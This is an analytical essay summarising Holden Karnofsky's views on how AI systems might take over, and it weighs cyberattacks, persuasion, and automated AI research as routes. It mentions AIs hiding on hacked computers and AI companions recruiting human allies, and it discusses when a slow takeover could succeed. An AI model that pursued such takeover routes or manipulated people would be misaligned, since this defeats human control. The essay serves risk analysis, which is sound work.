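In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky said that AIs no more capable than the best humans could take control through numbers alone. By the 2025 interview, he had a clearer view of what those AIs would need to do. He thought people overrated cyberattacks and persuasion, and he worried most about AI that could do scientific and technical research, especially on AI itself.

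His case against cyberattacks is mainly historical. Attacks on infrastructure have done little harm compared with physical attacks, because operators usually restart the equipment by hand within hours. People could also adopt stronger defences they now avoid as inconvenient, such as taking more systems offline or making payments harder to authorise. He thought attacks might become more frequent but that no single one was likely to be catastrophic. The attacks of autumn 2026 have fit that forecast so far.

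However, his argument is about the damage that attacks do, and an AI might break into computers for other reasons. In his own takeover story, the AIs use hacked computers as a place to hide and work.

Karnofsky argues that a million more scientists would help a field make much more progress, but a million more political consultants would change few votes. He says that changing people's behaviour is especially hard, but makes an exception for AI companions, which he thinks could recruit human allies by forming close relationships with them. Later experiments, in which chatbots got many people to sign petitions and give to charity, suggest that small actions are easier to prompt than he thought.

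He thinks research matters more because technology put humans in charge of other animals. In a conflict with AI, people would start with most of the resources and be defending what they already had. Judging by history, better technology is the main thing that can overcome both advantages. If AIs could also match people at AI research, he thinks there is about an even chance that they would make several years' progress within six to twelve months. The other abilities that people worry about, including persuasion, might then arrive too quickly for anyone to prepare.

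Karnofsky works at Anthropic, which his wife co-founded, so he is not a neutral judge of AI risks. He acknowledges that research may slow down because experiments need chips, however many researchers there are. Another reason he watches AI research is that companies are already trying hard to automate it, so their progress is easier to measure than an AI's skill at, say, designing robots.

If he is right, an AI limited to existing technology would probably lose an open conflict with people, however well it combined hacking, money and influence. That fits the written scenarios, which nearly all give the AI new weapons or robots before it turns on people. His argument is weaker against a slow takeover, because an AI that already ran a country's factories and armed forces would have the resources and defensive position that people have today.
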